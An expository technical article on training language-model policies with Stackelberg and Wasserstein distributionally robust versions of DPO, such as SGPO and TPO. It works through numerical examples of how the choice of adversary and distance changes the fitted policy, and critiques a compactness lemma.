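# Training a policy against the worst data shift within a Wasserstein ball: the leader-follower formulation

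## Background: preference training, shifted data and games with a first mover

Preference training adjusts a language model to favour the answers people prefer. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of them labelled "preferred". The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each response a probability for each prompt. Ordinary training fits the policy to the collected pairs, while distributionally robust training fits it to the least favourable data within a set distance of them. Robust training can be framed as a game in which the policy commits first and an adversary then replaces the data with the worst distribution within that distance. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the game to language models in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* and called the method SGPO. Their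 NeurIPS version, *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), keeps the two players but changes what the adversary can alter.

A training set is only one sample, and people will judge the finished model on other prompts and by other tastes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many things that affect human judgments, including culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the labelling interface. Some annotators make mistakes, while others disagree for good reason, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds verbose. Training can also push a policy towards responses unlike any that annotators compared. Self-annotation, in which the policy labels which of its own responses is better and then trains on those labels, is another source of error. Chu and colleagues start from only 2,000 human-labelled pairs and leave much of the remaining labelling to the policy, so an early bias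 can compound from round to round.

### From preference pairs to a loss

SGPO builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes as the foundation of modern preference alignment. DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The model sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y_w to response y_l at

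σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the policy to earn high reward. A penalty of strength β holds the policy near a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. This second problem has an exact solution:

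π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What is left is the reward gap, the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus that for the other one:

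ξ = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

DPO then makes the observed labels as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the training pairs of

ℓ(ξ) = −log σ(ξ) = log(1 + e^(−ξ)).

The formula for the reward holds exactly only at the optimal policy. DPO replaces the optimal policy with the one being trained, a substitution that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) spells out. ξ therefore describes the policy's probabilities and does not directly measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other. With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the reference probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other has a gap of about 0.14. Its loss on that pair drops from 0.693, the value at a gap of zero, to 0.626.

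Much of the later theory rests on the slope of this loss. Differentiating gives

ℓ′(ξ) = −e^(−ξ)/(1 + e^(−ξ)) = −1/(1 + e^ξ) = −σ(−ξ).

Since e^ξ is positive, the denominator 1 + e^ξ exceeds 1, so the slope lies strictly between −1 and 0. It is −0.98 at a gap of −4, −0.5 at zero and −0.02 at a gap of 4. Increasing the gap therefore always lowers the loss, and moving the gap by one unit changes the loss by less than one unit. The most a function can change per unit of distance in its input is called its Lipschitz constant, which is 1 for ℓ.

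The same factor σ(−ξ) weights each pair in DPO's gradient, so the pairs where the policy disagrees most strongly with the label get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. But the weight is a drawback when labels are noisy. If the policy confidently ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong, ξ is very negative and the wrong label gets nearly full weight.

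### Measuring how far data has shifted

Defining the worst data "nearby" requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the smallest total of mass times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into another. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far.

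Suppose four preference pairs have reward gaps of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each carries a quarter of the mass. Moving the quarter at 2 down to 0 takes ¼ × 2 = 0.5 units of work, where work is mass times distance. Moving the quarter at 2 to 1 and the quarter at 1 to 0 gives the same final distribution and takes the same work. No plan takes less, because the average gap has to fall by 0.5 and each unit of work lowers it by at most one. W1, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, is therefore 0.5.

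The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, compares probabilities point by point and becomes infinite when the two distributions are single points at different places. In that case, W1 is the distance between the points. W1 can therefore describe data that appears where the training sample had none, but it requires a definition of distance between two data points. Zhu and colleagues treat this definition as a modelling choice, since changing it changes which distributions count as close. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε is the set of all distributions within W1 distance ε of the training data's distribution.

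One inequality links this distance to losses. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then for any two distributions P and Q with finite means

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

The bound holds because a transport plan moves each bit of mass some distance d, which changes f by at most L·d. Averaging over the plan with the smallest mean distance gives the bound. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the stronger statement that W1 equals the largest difference in expectation over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, so no smaller general bound is possible. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) derive it from a more general duality result for optimal transport.

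In the example, the average DPO loss rises from 0.612 to 0.753 when the mass at 2 moves to 0. This increase of 0.14 is well below the limit of 0.5. Moving the mass at −1 to −3 is an equally large shift in Wasserstein distance, but it raises the average loss by 0.43 because the loss is steeper there.

### A leader, a follower and the order of play

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower responds after seeing it. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, for his work in 1934. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives adversarial training as an example, in which the first player picks a classifier and the second then picks the noise that damages that classifier most.

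Here the policy leads and the data distribution follows. Write P̂ for the distribution of the training pairs and take −ℓ(ξ) = log σ(ξ) as the policy's score on a pair. The general problem is

max over policies π of [ min over Q with W1(Q, P̂) ≤ ε of E_Q[−ℓ(ξ_π)] ].

The distribution Q that attains the inner minimum is the follower's best response. The follower need not represent a real opponent. Training against it covers every shift in the ball, because a policy scores at least as well on any other distribution in the ball as it does on the worst one. The game vocabulary makes the order of play explicit but doesn't change the objective. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, writes the same problem, with the signs reversed, as distributionally robust DPO.

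If each player's set of allowed moves is fixed, going first can hurt the leader but never help, and the size of the loss depends on the score. Suppose the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the score is (x − y)², which the leader tries to maximize and the follower to minimize. If the leader moves first, the follower copies x and the leader gets 0. If the follower moves first, its best choice is ½, and the leader responds with 0 or 1 and gets ¼.

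Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of play makes no difference in finite games where players may randomise, and Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958) extended the result to a much broader class of games. Sion's theorem requires mild continuity and convex sets of moves, at least one of them compact (for ordinary vectors, closed and bounded). The score must also be quasi-concave in the maximiser's move and quasi-convex in the minimiser's. Quasi-concave means that the moves scoring above any given level form a convex set; every concave function qualifies. The example above fails because (x − y)² is convex in x, the maximiser's move. A saddle point is a pair of moves where neither player gains by changing only their own, and every saddle point is also a Stackelberg solution, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows. The converse can fail even when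 the two orders give the same value. With score xy and both moves between −1 and 1, the leader's best move is 0, and every reply gives the same score. If the follower replies with 1, the leader would score higher by switching to 1, so the pair is not a saddle point.

The follower's side of the preference game meets the condition because an expected score is linear in Q and a mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball.

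Whether the order of moves affects the value depends on how the leader, the policy, is parameterised. If the policy were a table with a free logit for each of finitely many prompt–response combinations, the reward gap would be linear in the logits, because the normalising terms cancel. Since −ℓ is concave, the score would then be concave in the logits, and with a fixed ball Sion's theorem would give the same value whichever side moved first. But a neural network computes the logits from shared weights through many nonlinear layers, and the score is generally not even quasi-concave in the weights. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) treats this obstacle as intrinsic to learning with neural networks, unlike the compactness requirement, which bounded weights satisfy.

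A Stackelberg solution can exist even when a saddle point does not. Jin and colleagues point out that a continuous score on compact sets always has a Stackelberg solution, whereas the smooth function sin(x + y) has no saddle point in the plane.

Sion's theorem can also fail to apply when one player's move restricts the other's, whether or not neural networks are involved. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) studies such games. In its example, x and y lie between −1 and 1 and must satisfy x + y ≤ 0. One player picks x to minimise x² + y + 1 and the other picks y to maximise it. The function is convex in x and linear in y, so it meets Sion's conditions, yet the value is ¾ when the minimiser leads and 3 when the maximiser leads. The minimiser does much better by going first, which could not happen if each player's set of moves were fixed. This matters for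 the NeurIPS version of SGPO because its ball is centred on the policy's own reward gaps and so moves whenever the policy does.

### Worst-case value and regret

A policy's performance under shift can be measured by its worst-case value or its worst-case regret, and the two can rank policies differently. The worst-case value is the policy's expected score on the worst distribution in the ball. Regret on a given distribution is the best score any allowed policy could get there minus the score this policy gets, and worst-case regret is the largest regret over the ball.

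Consider two policies and two possible data distributions, one with clean labels and one labeled by annotators who answer almost at random. Always predicting fifty-fifty scores −0.69, and no policy can do much better on the noisy data.

| | Score, clean data | Score, noisy data | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.05 |
| Policy B | −0.40 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0.30 |

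Policy B's worst-case value is 0.05 higher than policy A's, but its value on the clean data is 0.30 lower. Policy A is never more than 0.05 behind policy B. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proves that this can happen by constructing a pair of distributions, one without noise and one with substantial noise. In that example, the choice with the best worst-case risk has a largest regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the choice that minimises regret directly. Neither criterion is wrong, and someone who cares about absolute performance on the hardest data may well want policy B. But the leader in SGPO maximises worst-case value, while the main guarantee of Chu and colleagues concerns regret, so connecting the two requires a separate proof.

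### Where the idea comes from

According to Goktas and Greenwald, Abraham Wald studied leader-follower games of this kind in 1945. Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimization to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For decades the field mostly used sets of distributions defined by a few moments, although very different distributions can share the same moments. Pflug and Wozabal put a transport-distance ball around a reference distribution in 2007, for portfolio selection, and by 2018 Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, had shown that many such problems reduce to finite convex programs. The idea was later applied to preference training, where Dong credits Xu and colleagues with versions of DPO for both Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler balls. *TPO* (2026) sets up a three-level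 robust problem for DPO, while Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, work with rankings of lists of responses. Their adversary can change the ranking but not the prompt or the responses, and sorting the responses from the lowest implied reward to the highest gives the worst case.

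## Choosing what the adversary may change

Besides rankings, an adversary may be allowed to change prompts, labels, the text of the responses, or the reward gaps that the policy computes from them. A Wasserstein ball can be defined over any of these, but they lead to different trained policies. For one of them, robust training returns exactly the policy that ordinary DPO would produce.

### SGPO's two formulations

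In the first version of SGPO, from February 2025, Chu and colleagues define the ball over pairs of responses. The follower may replace either response or both, as long as the average distance moved is at most ε. Their guarantees use a constant L_R, the most that the policy's implied reward can change per unit of distance between two responses. If the responses in a pair move a total distance d, the gap between their rewards changes by at most L_R·d. The DPO loss changes by no more than this gap does, so a shift of size ε raises the policy's expected loss by at most L_R·ε.

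For a language model, L_R is hard to determine. The implied reward is β times the logarithm of a probability ratio, which has no lower bound as a response becomes less likely under the policy. With β = 0.1, a one-word edit that makes a response a thousand times less likely under the policy, without changing its probability under the reference model, lowers the reward by 0.69. L_R also depends on the policy, so it changes during training.

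The NeurIPS version defines the ball over reward gaps instead. Each preference pair becomes a single number ξ, and the distance between two pairs is the difference between their numbers. Since the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in ξ, a bound no longer needs L_R, and no distance between texts has to be defined. The first version defines the ball over response pairs in its main text, but a footnote already builds the empirical distribution from reward gaps, and the algorithm solves the game by moving gaps.

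A drawback of measuring distance in gaps is that the same labelling errors can fall inside or outside the ball, depending on the policy. Swapping the label on a pair turns ξ into −ξ, a distance of 2|ξ|. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong. If every gap is 0.5, correcting those labels shifts the distribution by 0.01. If the policy has grown more confident and every gap is 4, the same corrections shift it by 0.08. So a ball of radius 0.05 would cover these errors early in training but not later.

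### One feature, four fitted policies

A policy with one parameter, θ, shows how much the choice matters. Let the implied reward of a response be θ times the number of sources it cites. Let ψ be the number of sources in the preferred response minus the number in the other, so the reward gap is θψ. In 80% of the training pairs ψ = +1, meaning the annotator chose the response with one more source, and in the other 20% ψ = −1. The fitted probability that an annotator prefers the response with one more source is σ(θ). The radius is ε = 0.1 throughout.

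Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss

A(θ) = 0.8 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^θ).

Its slope is −0.8(1 − σ(θ)) + 0.2σ(θ), which simplifies to σ(θ) − 0.8. The minimum is therefore at σ(θ) = 0.80, where the policy reproduces the frequency in the data.

The follower can instead change how much each kind of pair counts, while ψ stays at +1 or −1. These values are 2 apart, so shifting a share s of the pairs from one to the other uses 2s of the budget, and a budget of 0.1 allows s = 0.05. When θ is positive, the loss is higher at ψ = −1, so the follower turns the 80/20 split into 75/25. The slope becomes σ(θ) − 0.75 and the fitted probability falls to 0.75. Equivalently, log(1 + e^θ) exceeds log(1 + e^(−θ)) by exactly θ, so shifting 5% of the pairs adds a penalty of 0.05θ. A negative θ can't do better, because the follower would then shift pairs the other way and the loss would stay above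 its value at θ = 0.

Next, the follower may move ψ to any value. As a function of ψ, the loss log(1 + e^(−θψ)) has Lipschitz constant |θ|, so the follower can raise the average loss by at most ε|θ|. It can get arbitrarily close to that limit by moving very few pairs very far. At θ = 0.847 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0847. Moving 1% of the pairs from ψ = −1 to ψ = −11 uses the whole budget and adds 0.0812 to the average loss, while moving 0.1% of them from −1 to −101 uses the same budget and adds 0.0844. The leader therefore minimises A(θ) + 0.1|θ|. For positive θ the slope is σ(θ) − 0.8 + 0.1, which is zero at σ(θ) = 0.70.

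In the final case, the ball is on the gaps θψ, and the follower can push them down without limit. The loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in the gap for every θ, and its slope approaches −1 as the gap becomes very negative. Moving a few gaps very far down now adds 0.1 to the average loss, whichever θ the leader chooses. Adding this constant doesn't change which θ minimizes the loss, so the fitted probability returns to 0.80.

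| What the follower may change | Penalty for θ > 0 | Fitted θ | Fitted probability σ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| The weights on ψ = +1 and ψ = −1 | 0.05θ | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| ψ itself | 0.1θ | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The gap θψ, without a clip limit | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |

The gap ball loses its effect because its radius in ψ shrinks as the policy becomes more sensitive. Changing ψ by one unit changes the gap by θ units, so a radius of 0.1 in gaps is a radius of 0.1/θ in ψ, which is 0.2 when θ = 0.5 and 0.07 when θ = 1.39. A larger θ makes the policy more sensitive to each unit of change in ψ but proportionally reduces how much ψ can change, so the two effects cancel.

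This cancellation also holds for a full language model, not just a one-parameter policy. If the follower can lower the gaps without limit, it adds ε to the loss of every policy, so the robust problem has the same solutions as DPO. A clip limit, the lowest gap the follower may create, breaks the equality because the added loss then depends on where the policy's gaps lie.

The third row of the table corresponds to the first version of SGPO. If the distance between two responses is the difference in how many sources they cite, then L_R is |θ|, and a ball on response pairs gives 0.70. Robust training acts as a penalty on sensitivity, which the leader reduces by choosing a smaller θ. If L_R is instead a single upper limit for all policies, the bound L_R·ε is still valid, but it is the same for every policy and gives no reason to prefer one to another.

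### Reweighting and transport

Chu and colleagues describe their follower as adversarially reweighting the preference pairs, which is a loose description of a Wasserstein adversary. In the formula they use for the worst distribution, each data point can split into several parts, and each part can move to a new position. Reweighting is the special case in which all the mass that leaves one existing point moves to another. The second and third rows of the table use the same radius and distance, and letting the adversary create new values of ψ lowers the fitted probability from 0.75 to 0.70.

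That extra freedom matters only if the follower can go beyond the range of the data. If ψ had to stay between −1 and +1, transport would do no more damage than reweighting. The loss is convex in ψ and gets steeper as ψ falls, so the follower gains most per unit of distance by moving a pair all the way from +1 to −1, where there is already data. The change from 0.75 to 0.70 comes entirely from invented pairs such as ψ = −11, where an annotator prefers a response with eleven fewer sources. Whether a policy should prepare for such pairs depends on the application.

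With a Kullback–Leibler ball, the follower can only reweight the training pairs, because placing mass where the training data had none makes the divergence infinite. Its worst distribution multiplies the weight of each pair by a factor that grows exponentially with the pair's loss. In the example, the 75/25 split has a divergence of 0.0074 from the original 80/20 split, so a Kullback–Leibler ball of that radius gives the same fitted probability of 0.75. A radius of 0.1 would allow a split of roughly 60/40. Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler radii are on different scales, so comparing methods at the same numerical radius means little.

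Reweighting needs no distance between texts, but it therefore treats two nearly identical pairs as no closer than two unrelated ones. It also handles wrong labels badly, because a confident policy has a high loss on a mislabelled pair and a Kullback–Leibler follower gives that pair more weight. But the follower can't introduce an error that isn't in the sample. *TPO* describes earlier work by Xu and colleagues that built both Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler balls, each over the whole distribution of preference data.

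Limiting the follower to reweighting existing pairs would not fix the problem with the ball on gaps. The two existing gaps, θ and −θ, are 2θ apart, so with a budget of 0.1 the follower can move a share 0.05/θ of the pairs, raising the loss by θ for each. The total increase is 0.05 for any θ large enough that the follower doesn't run out of pairs to move, and the fitted probability is again 0.80.

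### What counts as a small change to a text

Defining a Wasserstein ball over prompts or responses requires a distance between texts, and the obvious candidates all have flaws. Counting edits is simple, but "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by only one character, while two paraphrases of the same advice may share hardly any words. A policy that must score well on every text within a few edits may have to treat a correct dose and a dangerous one alike.

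Distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, comes closer to a distance in meaning. But it inherits the encoder's errors, and most points in the embedding space correspond to no text, so a follower that moves freely in that space can train the policy against inputs nobody could type. Using the reward gap as the distance avoids both problems by discarding nearly everything about the text, so a cooking question and a medical question with equal gaps are at distance zero.

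The units matter as much as the kind of distance. Suppose someone records ψ as +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1, and keeps ε = 0.1. The data contain the same information, but every distance is ten times larger, so the follower can do only a tenth of the damage. The fitted probability under transport rises from 0.70 to 0.79. A radius therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the scale. A sensible way to do that is to measure how far texts move under changes that are likely to occur in use, such as rewording by a different group of users.

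The modeller also chooses how distance counts toward the follower's budget. W1 multiplies mass by distance, so the follower in the example could use its budget on a handful of extreme pairs. Replacing distance with half the squared distance makes that tactic use much more of the budget. Moving 1% of the pairs by 10 units uses 0.1 under W1 and 0.5 under the squared version, while moving 0.1% of them by 100 units uses 0.1 under W1 and 5 under the squared version.

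The first version of SGPO drops the prompt from its notation, which leaves the distance between two prompts unspecified. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines its Wasserstein distance and its regret separately for each prompt, so it doesn't have to compare answers to different prompts. It models human preferences as a population of hidden reward functions that vary by user.

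### Separate limits for groups, prompts and labels

*TPO*, from October 2026, divides the preference pairs into groups and lets the adversary change each group's share of the data, the prompts within a group, and the labels on the pairs. Instead of using a single distance for all three kinds of change, it gives each one its own radius and its own way of measuring the size of a change. The responses stay the same because no new ones are generated in a fixed dataset.

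At the group level, the adversary can only change how much weight each group gets. Groups have no natural ordering, so the transport cost equals the amount of weight moved, whichever groups it moves between. With two equal groups and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can make the split 60/40. At the prompt level, the adversary can move a prompt's embedding, at a transport cost of half the squared distance. Changing the responses attached to the prompt has infinite cost, so the adversary cannot change them.

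At the label level, flipping a label costs 1, however different the two responses are. A radius of ρ lets the adversary flip each pair's label with probability at most ρ. Since a flip changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−ξ)) to log(1 + e^ξ), it raises the loss by exactly ξ. The adversary uses its full allowance when ξ is positive and does nothing when ξ is negative, because a flip would then help the policy. The worst-case loss on a pair is

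log(1 + e^(−ξ)) + ρ · max(ξ, 0).

The ordinary DPO loss on a pair always falls as the gap ξ widens. With this penalty and ρ below one half, the loss on a single pair is smallest where σ(ξ) = 1 − ρ, so the policy stops becoming more confident once its confidence matches the assumed reliability of the labels. For ρ = 0.1, this happens at a gap of 2.20. If ρ is one half or more, the best gap is zero.

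In the example with cited sources, a label radius of 0.1 penalises only the 80% of pairs that the policy ranks correctly, so the total penalty is 0.08θ and the fitted probability is 0.72. TPO's adversary can't transfer the unused allowance from the other 20%. If it had a single allowance for flipping 10% of all labels, it would use all of it on the correctly ranked pairs, and the fitted probability would be 0.70.

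The adversary has an independent allowance at each of the three levels, so *TPO* can solve the adversary's problem from the inside out, starting with the labels for each pair, then the prompts, and finally the group shares. The separate allowances also make the formulation pessimistic, because the policy is trained against the worst groups, prompts and labels all at once, even if these shifts rarely coincide in practice.

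The algorithm's prompt step differs from the exact Wasserstein problem. In the exact version, a penalty γ on squared movement adjusts until the adversary's total movement fits the radius. Recomputing γ at every training step would be too slow, so *TPO* fixes it in advance and limits each embedding's movement to √(2ρ), where ρ is now the prompt radius. If the algorithm finds the best move under these rules, its objective is at least as high as the loss when every prompt moves by up to that limit. But a Wasserstein adversary could leave most prompts unchanged and move a few much further, and the capped objective can miss the resulting loss.

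*TPO* also proves that the fitted parameters approach those it would find with unlimited data. The error shrinks roughly with the inverse fourth root of the number of pairs in the smallest group, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many pairs in that group. The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from the normalising term, and that the data vary in every direction of the feature space. Neither condition holds for a large neural network trained end to end.

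### When the follower is another policy

Some Stackelberg games for preference training do not use a ball of distributions. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a game between two language-model policies. The leader writes a response y to a prompt. The follower reads the prompt and y, then writes a response y′ that people should prefer to y. A fixed preference function p gives the probability that y wins the comparison. The leader is trained to raise this probability and the follower to lower it. A separate penalty keeps each player near its own reference policy.

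The follower changes only the competing response, and the game takes the preferences as given. If p is wrong, both players learn from the same error. However, this design can handle preferences that no reward function can represent. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Under Bradley–Terry, a majority for A over B means that A has the higher reward. The three reward differences around the cycle must sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. DPO assumes Bradley–Terry, and SGPO inherits that assumption. A follower that shifts the data can change which rewards fit best, but it can't make them cyclic.

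Without the penalties, the leader in this example picks A, which wins 40% of comparisons against the follower's best reply, C. B would win only 35% against the follower's best reply to it, and C only 25%. If the follower then tries to improve on each new response, it moves from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. Pásztor and colleagues see this as useful when a user's taste differs from the average, since a few rounds of refinement cover all three plausible answers.

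In SGPO the follower sees the policy, but in this game it sees the response that the policy produced, so the leader can't protect itself by randomising. If the follower knew only the leader's probabilities, the leader could mix A, B and C to win half of the comparisons against any reply. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues found that the follower outperformed policies trained with a reward model and policies trained for simultaneous play, while the leader did about as well as the policy trained for simultaneous play. The gain therefore came from the second answer. SGPO has no second answer to offer users, because its follower is used only in training.

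Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, keep this order of play but give the players a different aim. They train several preference models on human comparisons and measure doubt by the variance of the models' predictions. If two models give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01; if they give 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.09. The leader writes a response meant to keep this variance low, and the follower writes an alternative meant to make it as high as possible. They do this to find comparisons that the preference models may get wrong, so that people can label them.

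With a penalty of strength τ, the follower's best response multiplies the reference probability of each alternative by e^(variance/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference policy gives the two alternatives above equal probability and τ = 0.04, the follower chooses the one with variance 0.09 about 88% of the time. This is the same exponential reweighting that a Kullback–Leibler ball produces, but applied to responses that a model could write instead of pairs in a dataset. The reference policy gives every response some probability, so the follower can choose texts that no annotator has seen, though it rarely chooses those with very low reference probability.

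Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is only a stand-in for error, since the models may all share a mistake, or their average may be right even when they disagree. They count a comparison as a real error when the models' average prediction reverses a clear human preference. In small experiments, with a synthetic judge in place of people, the trained policies found such errors more often than the reference policies. Training the leader only for agreement does not directly encourage good answers, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has to preserve their quality.

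## Computing the follower's best response

When the Wasserstein ball is defined on reward gaps, the follower's problem depends on the training pairs only through their gaps. The policy stays fixed while the follower moves, so each of the N training pairs has a single gap ξ_i, and P̂ puts mass 1/N on each. The follower chooses the distribution Q within W1 distance ε of P̂ that maximizes the expected loss E_Q[ℓ], where ℓ(ξ) = log(1 + e^(−ξ)) as before. Such a distribution exists only if there is a limit on how far the follower can lower a gap.

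### Without a lower limit

Suppose first that a gap can take any value on the real line. Then

sup over Q with W1(Q, P̂) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ] = E_P̂[ℓ] + ε.

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that the expected loss does not exceed under any allowed distribution. In the NeurIPS version of SGPO, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state a lemma about this supremum, taken from a theorem on convex losses that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015). The theorem multiplies ε by the steepest slope the loss reaches or approaches. For the DPO loss, that slope has absolute value 1.

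The result also has a short direct proof. The expected loss can't rise by more than ε, because ℓ has Lipschitz constant 1. To see that it can get as close to ε as the follower likes, take a pair with gap ξ and send a mass of ε/ρ down by a distance ρ. (ρ must be at least Nε, since one pair has only 1/N of the mass.) This uses work ε whatever ρ is, and it raises the expected loss by

ε − (ε/ρ) · [log(1 + e^ξ) − log(1 + e^(ξ−ρ))].

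The bracket is positive and smaller than log(1 + e^ξ), so the shortfall goes to zero as ρ grows.

But some shortfall always remains, because no distribution in the ball reaches E_P̂[ℓ] + ε. The slope of ℓ lies strictly between −1 and 0, so moving a bit of mass by a distance d changes its loss by less than d. A plan that moves any mass therefore raises the expected loss by less than the work it uses, which is at most ε, and a plan that moves nothing leaves the expected loss unchanged.

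The four gaps from the background section, −1, 0, 1 and 2, show the follower chasing this value. Their mean loss is 0.612. With ε = 0.65, the follower can take a little mass from the pair at −1 and send it a long way down:

| Destination | Mass moved | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0722 | 1.2390 |
| −100 | 0.0066 | 1.2596 |
| −1000 | 0.00065 | 1.2614 |
| Supremum | – | 1.2616 |

Each row gives a higher expected loss than the one above it by moving less mass further. In general, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn construct a worst-case distribution where one exists, and otherwise a sequence of distributions that approaches the worst value. They also give an example where all the data sit at 0 and the loss is ξ². Moving a mass of ε/ρ out to ρ then gives an expected loss of ερ, which grows without bound as ρ increases, however small the radius ε. This doesn't happen with the DPO loss because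 it grows only linearly as the gap falls.

### Why the ball is not compact

The missing best response points to a mistake in the theory of the NeurIPS version, because a continuous function on a compact set always attains its maximum. Chu and colleagues assert in a lemma that the Wasserstein ball is compact in the W1 distance, and they use this to prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists. In a W1-compact set, every sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges in W1 to a member of the set.

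The distributions in the table are a counterexample. As the moved mass shrinks, the expectation of any bounded continuous function approaches its value under P̂, so the sequence converges weakly to P̂. A subsequence that converged in W1 would also converge weakly to the same limit, so that limit would be P̂. But every distribution in the sequence is exactly 0.65 from P̂ in W1, so no subsequence converges in W1.

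The proof also fails under weak convergence. The ball is weakly compact, but the expected loss is no longer continuous. It rises towards 1.262 along the sequence but is 0.612 at the weak limit.

In the first version of SGPO, Chu and colleagues avoid this particular problem by assuming that the responses lie in a bounded region and that the ball is compact. If the region is also closed, the ball is automatically compact. Reward gaps that range over the whole real line are not bounded in this way.

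The leader's problem is unaffected, because the worst case still adds the same ε to every policy's loss. The follower has responses arbitrarily close to optimal, but for every policy and every positive radius, it has no exact best response to put in the equilibrium pair.

### With a clip limit

A best response exists once the follower can lower gaps no further than a clip limit a, and finding it takes little more than sorting. The limit must be at or below the lowest gap in the data, or P̂ would violate it.

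Suppose the follower moves some mass from ξ down to z, where a ≤ z < ξ. The rise in loss per unit of work is

[ℓ(z) − ℓ(ξ)] / (ξ − z).

This is the steepness of the chord joining the two points on the loss curve. Since ℓ is convex, the chord gets steeper when either end moves left.

The follower should therefore send all the mass it moves straight to a. If it moved a mass m from ξ to some z above a, it could instead move the smaller mass m(ξ − z)/(ξ − a) from ξ to a with the same work. The loss would rise more because the chord to a is steeper.

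It also settles which pairs to move. The rise per unit of work for a full drop is

r(ξ) = [ℓ(a) − ℓ(ξ)] / (ξ − a),

and r is larger for lower gaps. If the follower has moved mass from a high gap while some mass remains at a lower one, it can switch a little of its budget to the lower gap and do more damage. Raising a gap uses work to lower the loss, so the follower never does it.

The follower's best response is therefore to sort the gaps from lowest to highest and move each pair's mass to a, in that order, until the budget runs out. If the budget runs out partway through a pair, the rest of that pair's mass stays where it was. If ε is at least the average gap minus a, the follower can move all the mass to a.

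In the four-point example with a = −3 and ε = 0.65, the figures are:

| Gap | Distance to −3 | Rise in loss per unit of mass | Rise in loss per unit of work | Mass moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.735 | 0.868 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 3 | 2.355 | 0.785 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.735 | 0.684 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.922 | 0.584 | 0 |

Moving the whole quarter at −1 takes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 units of work. The remaining 0.15 pays for 0.15/3 = 0.05 of the mass at 0. The best response has 0.30 of the mass at −3, 0.20 at 0, and a quarter each at 1 and 2. Its mean loss is

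0.612 + 0.25 × 1.735 + 0.05 × 2.355 = 1.163,

compared with the bound of 1.262 when there is no clip limit.

Other ways of using the same budget raise the mean loss noticeably less. Lowering every gap by 0.65 gives a mean loss of 0.915. Starting from the largest gap, by moving 0.13 of the mass at 2, gives 0.991. The pair at 2 would have the largest rise in loss, but it is so far from the limit that the budget moves very little of it.

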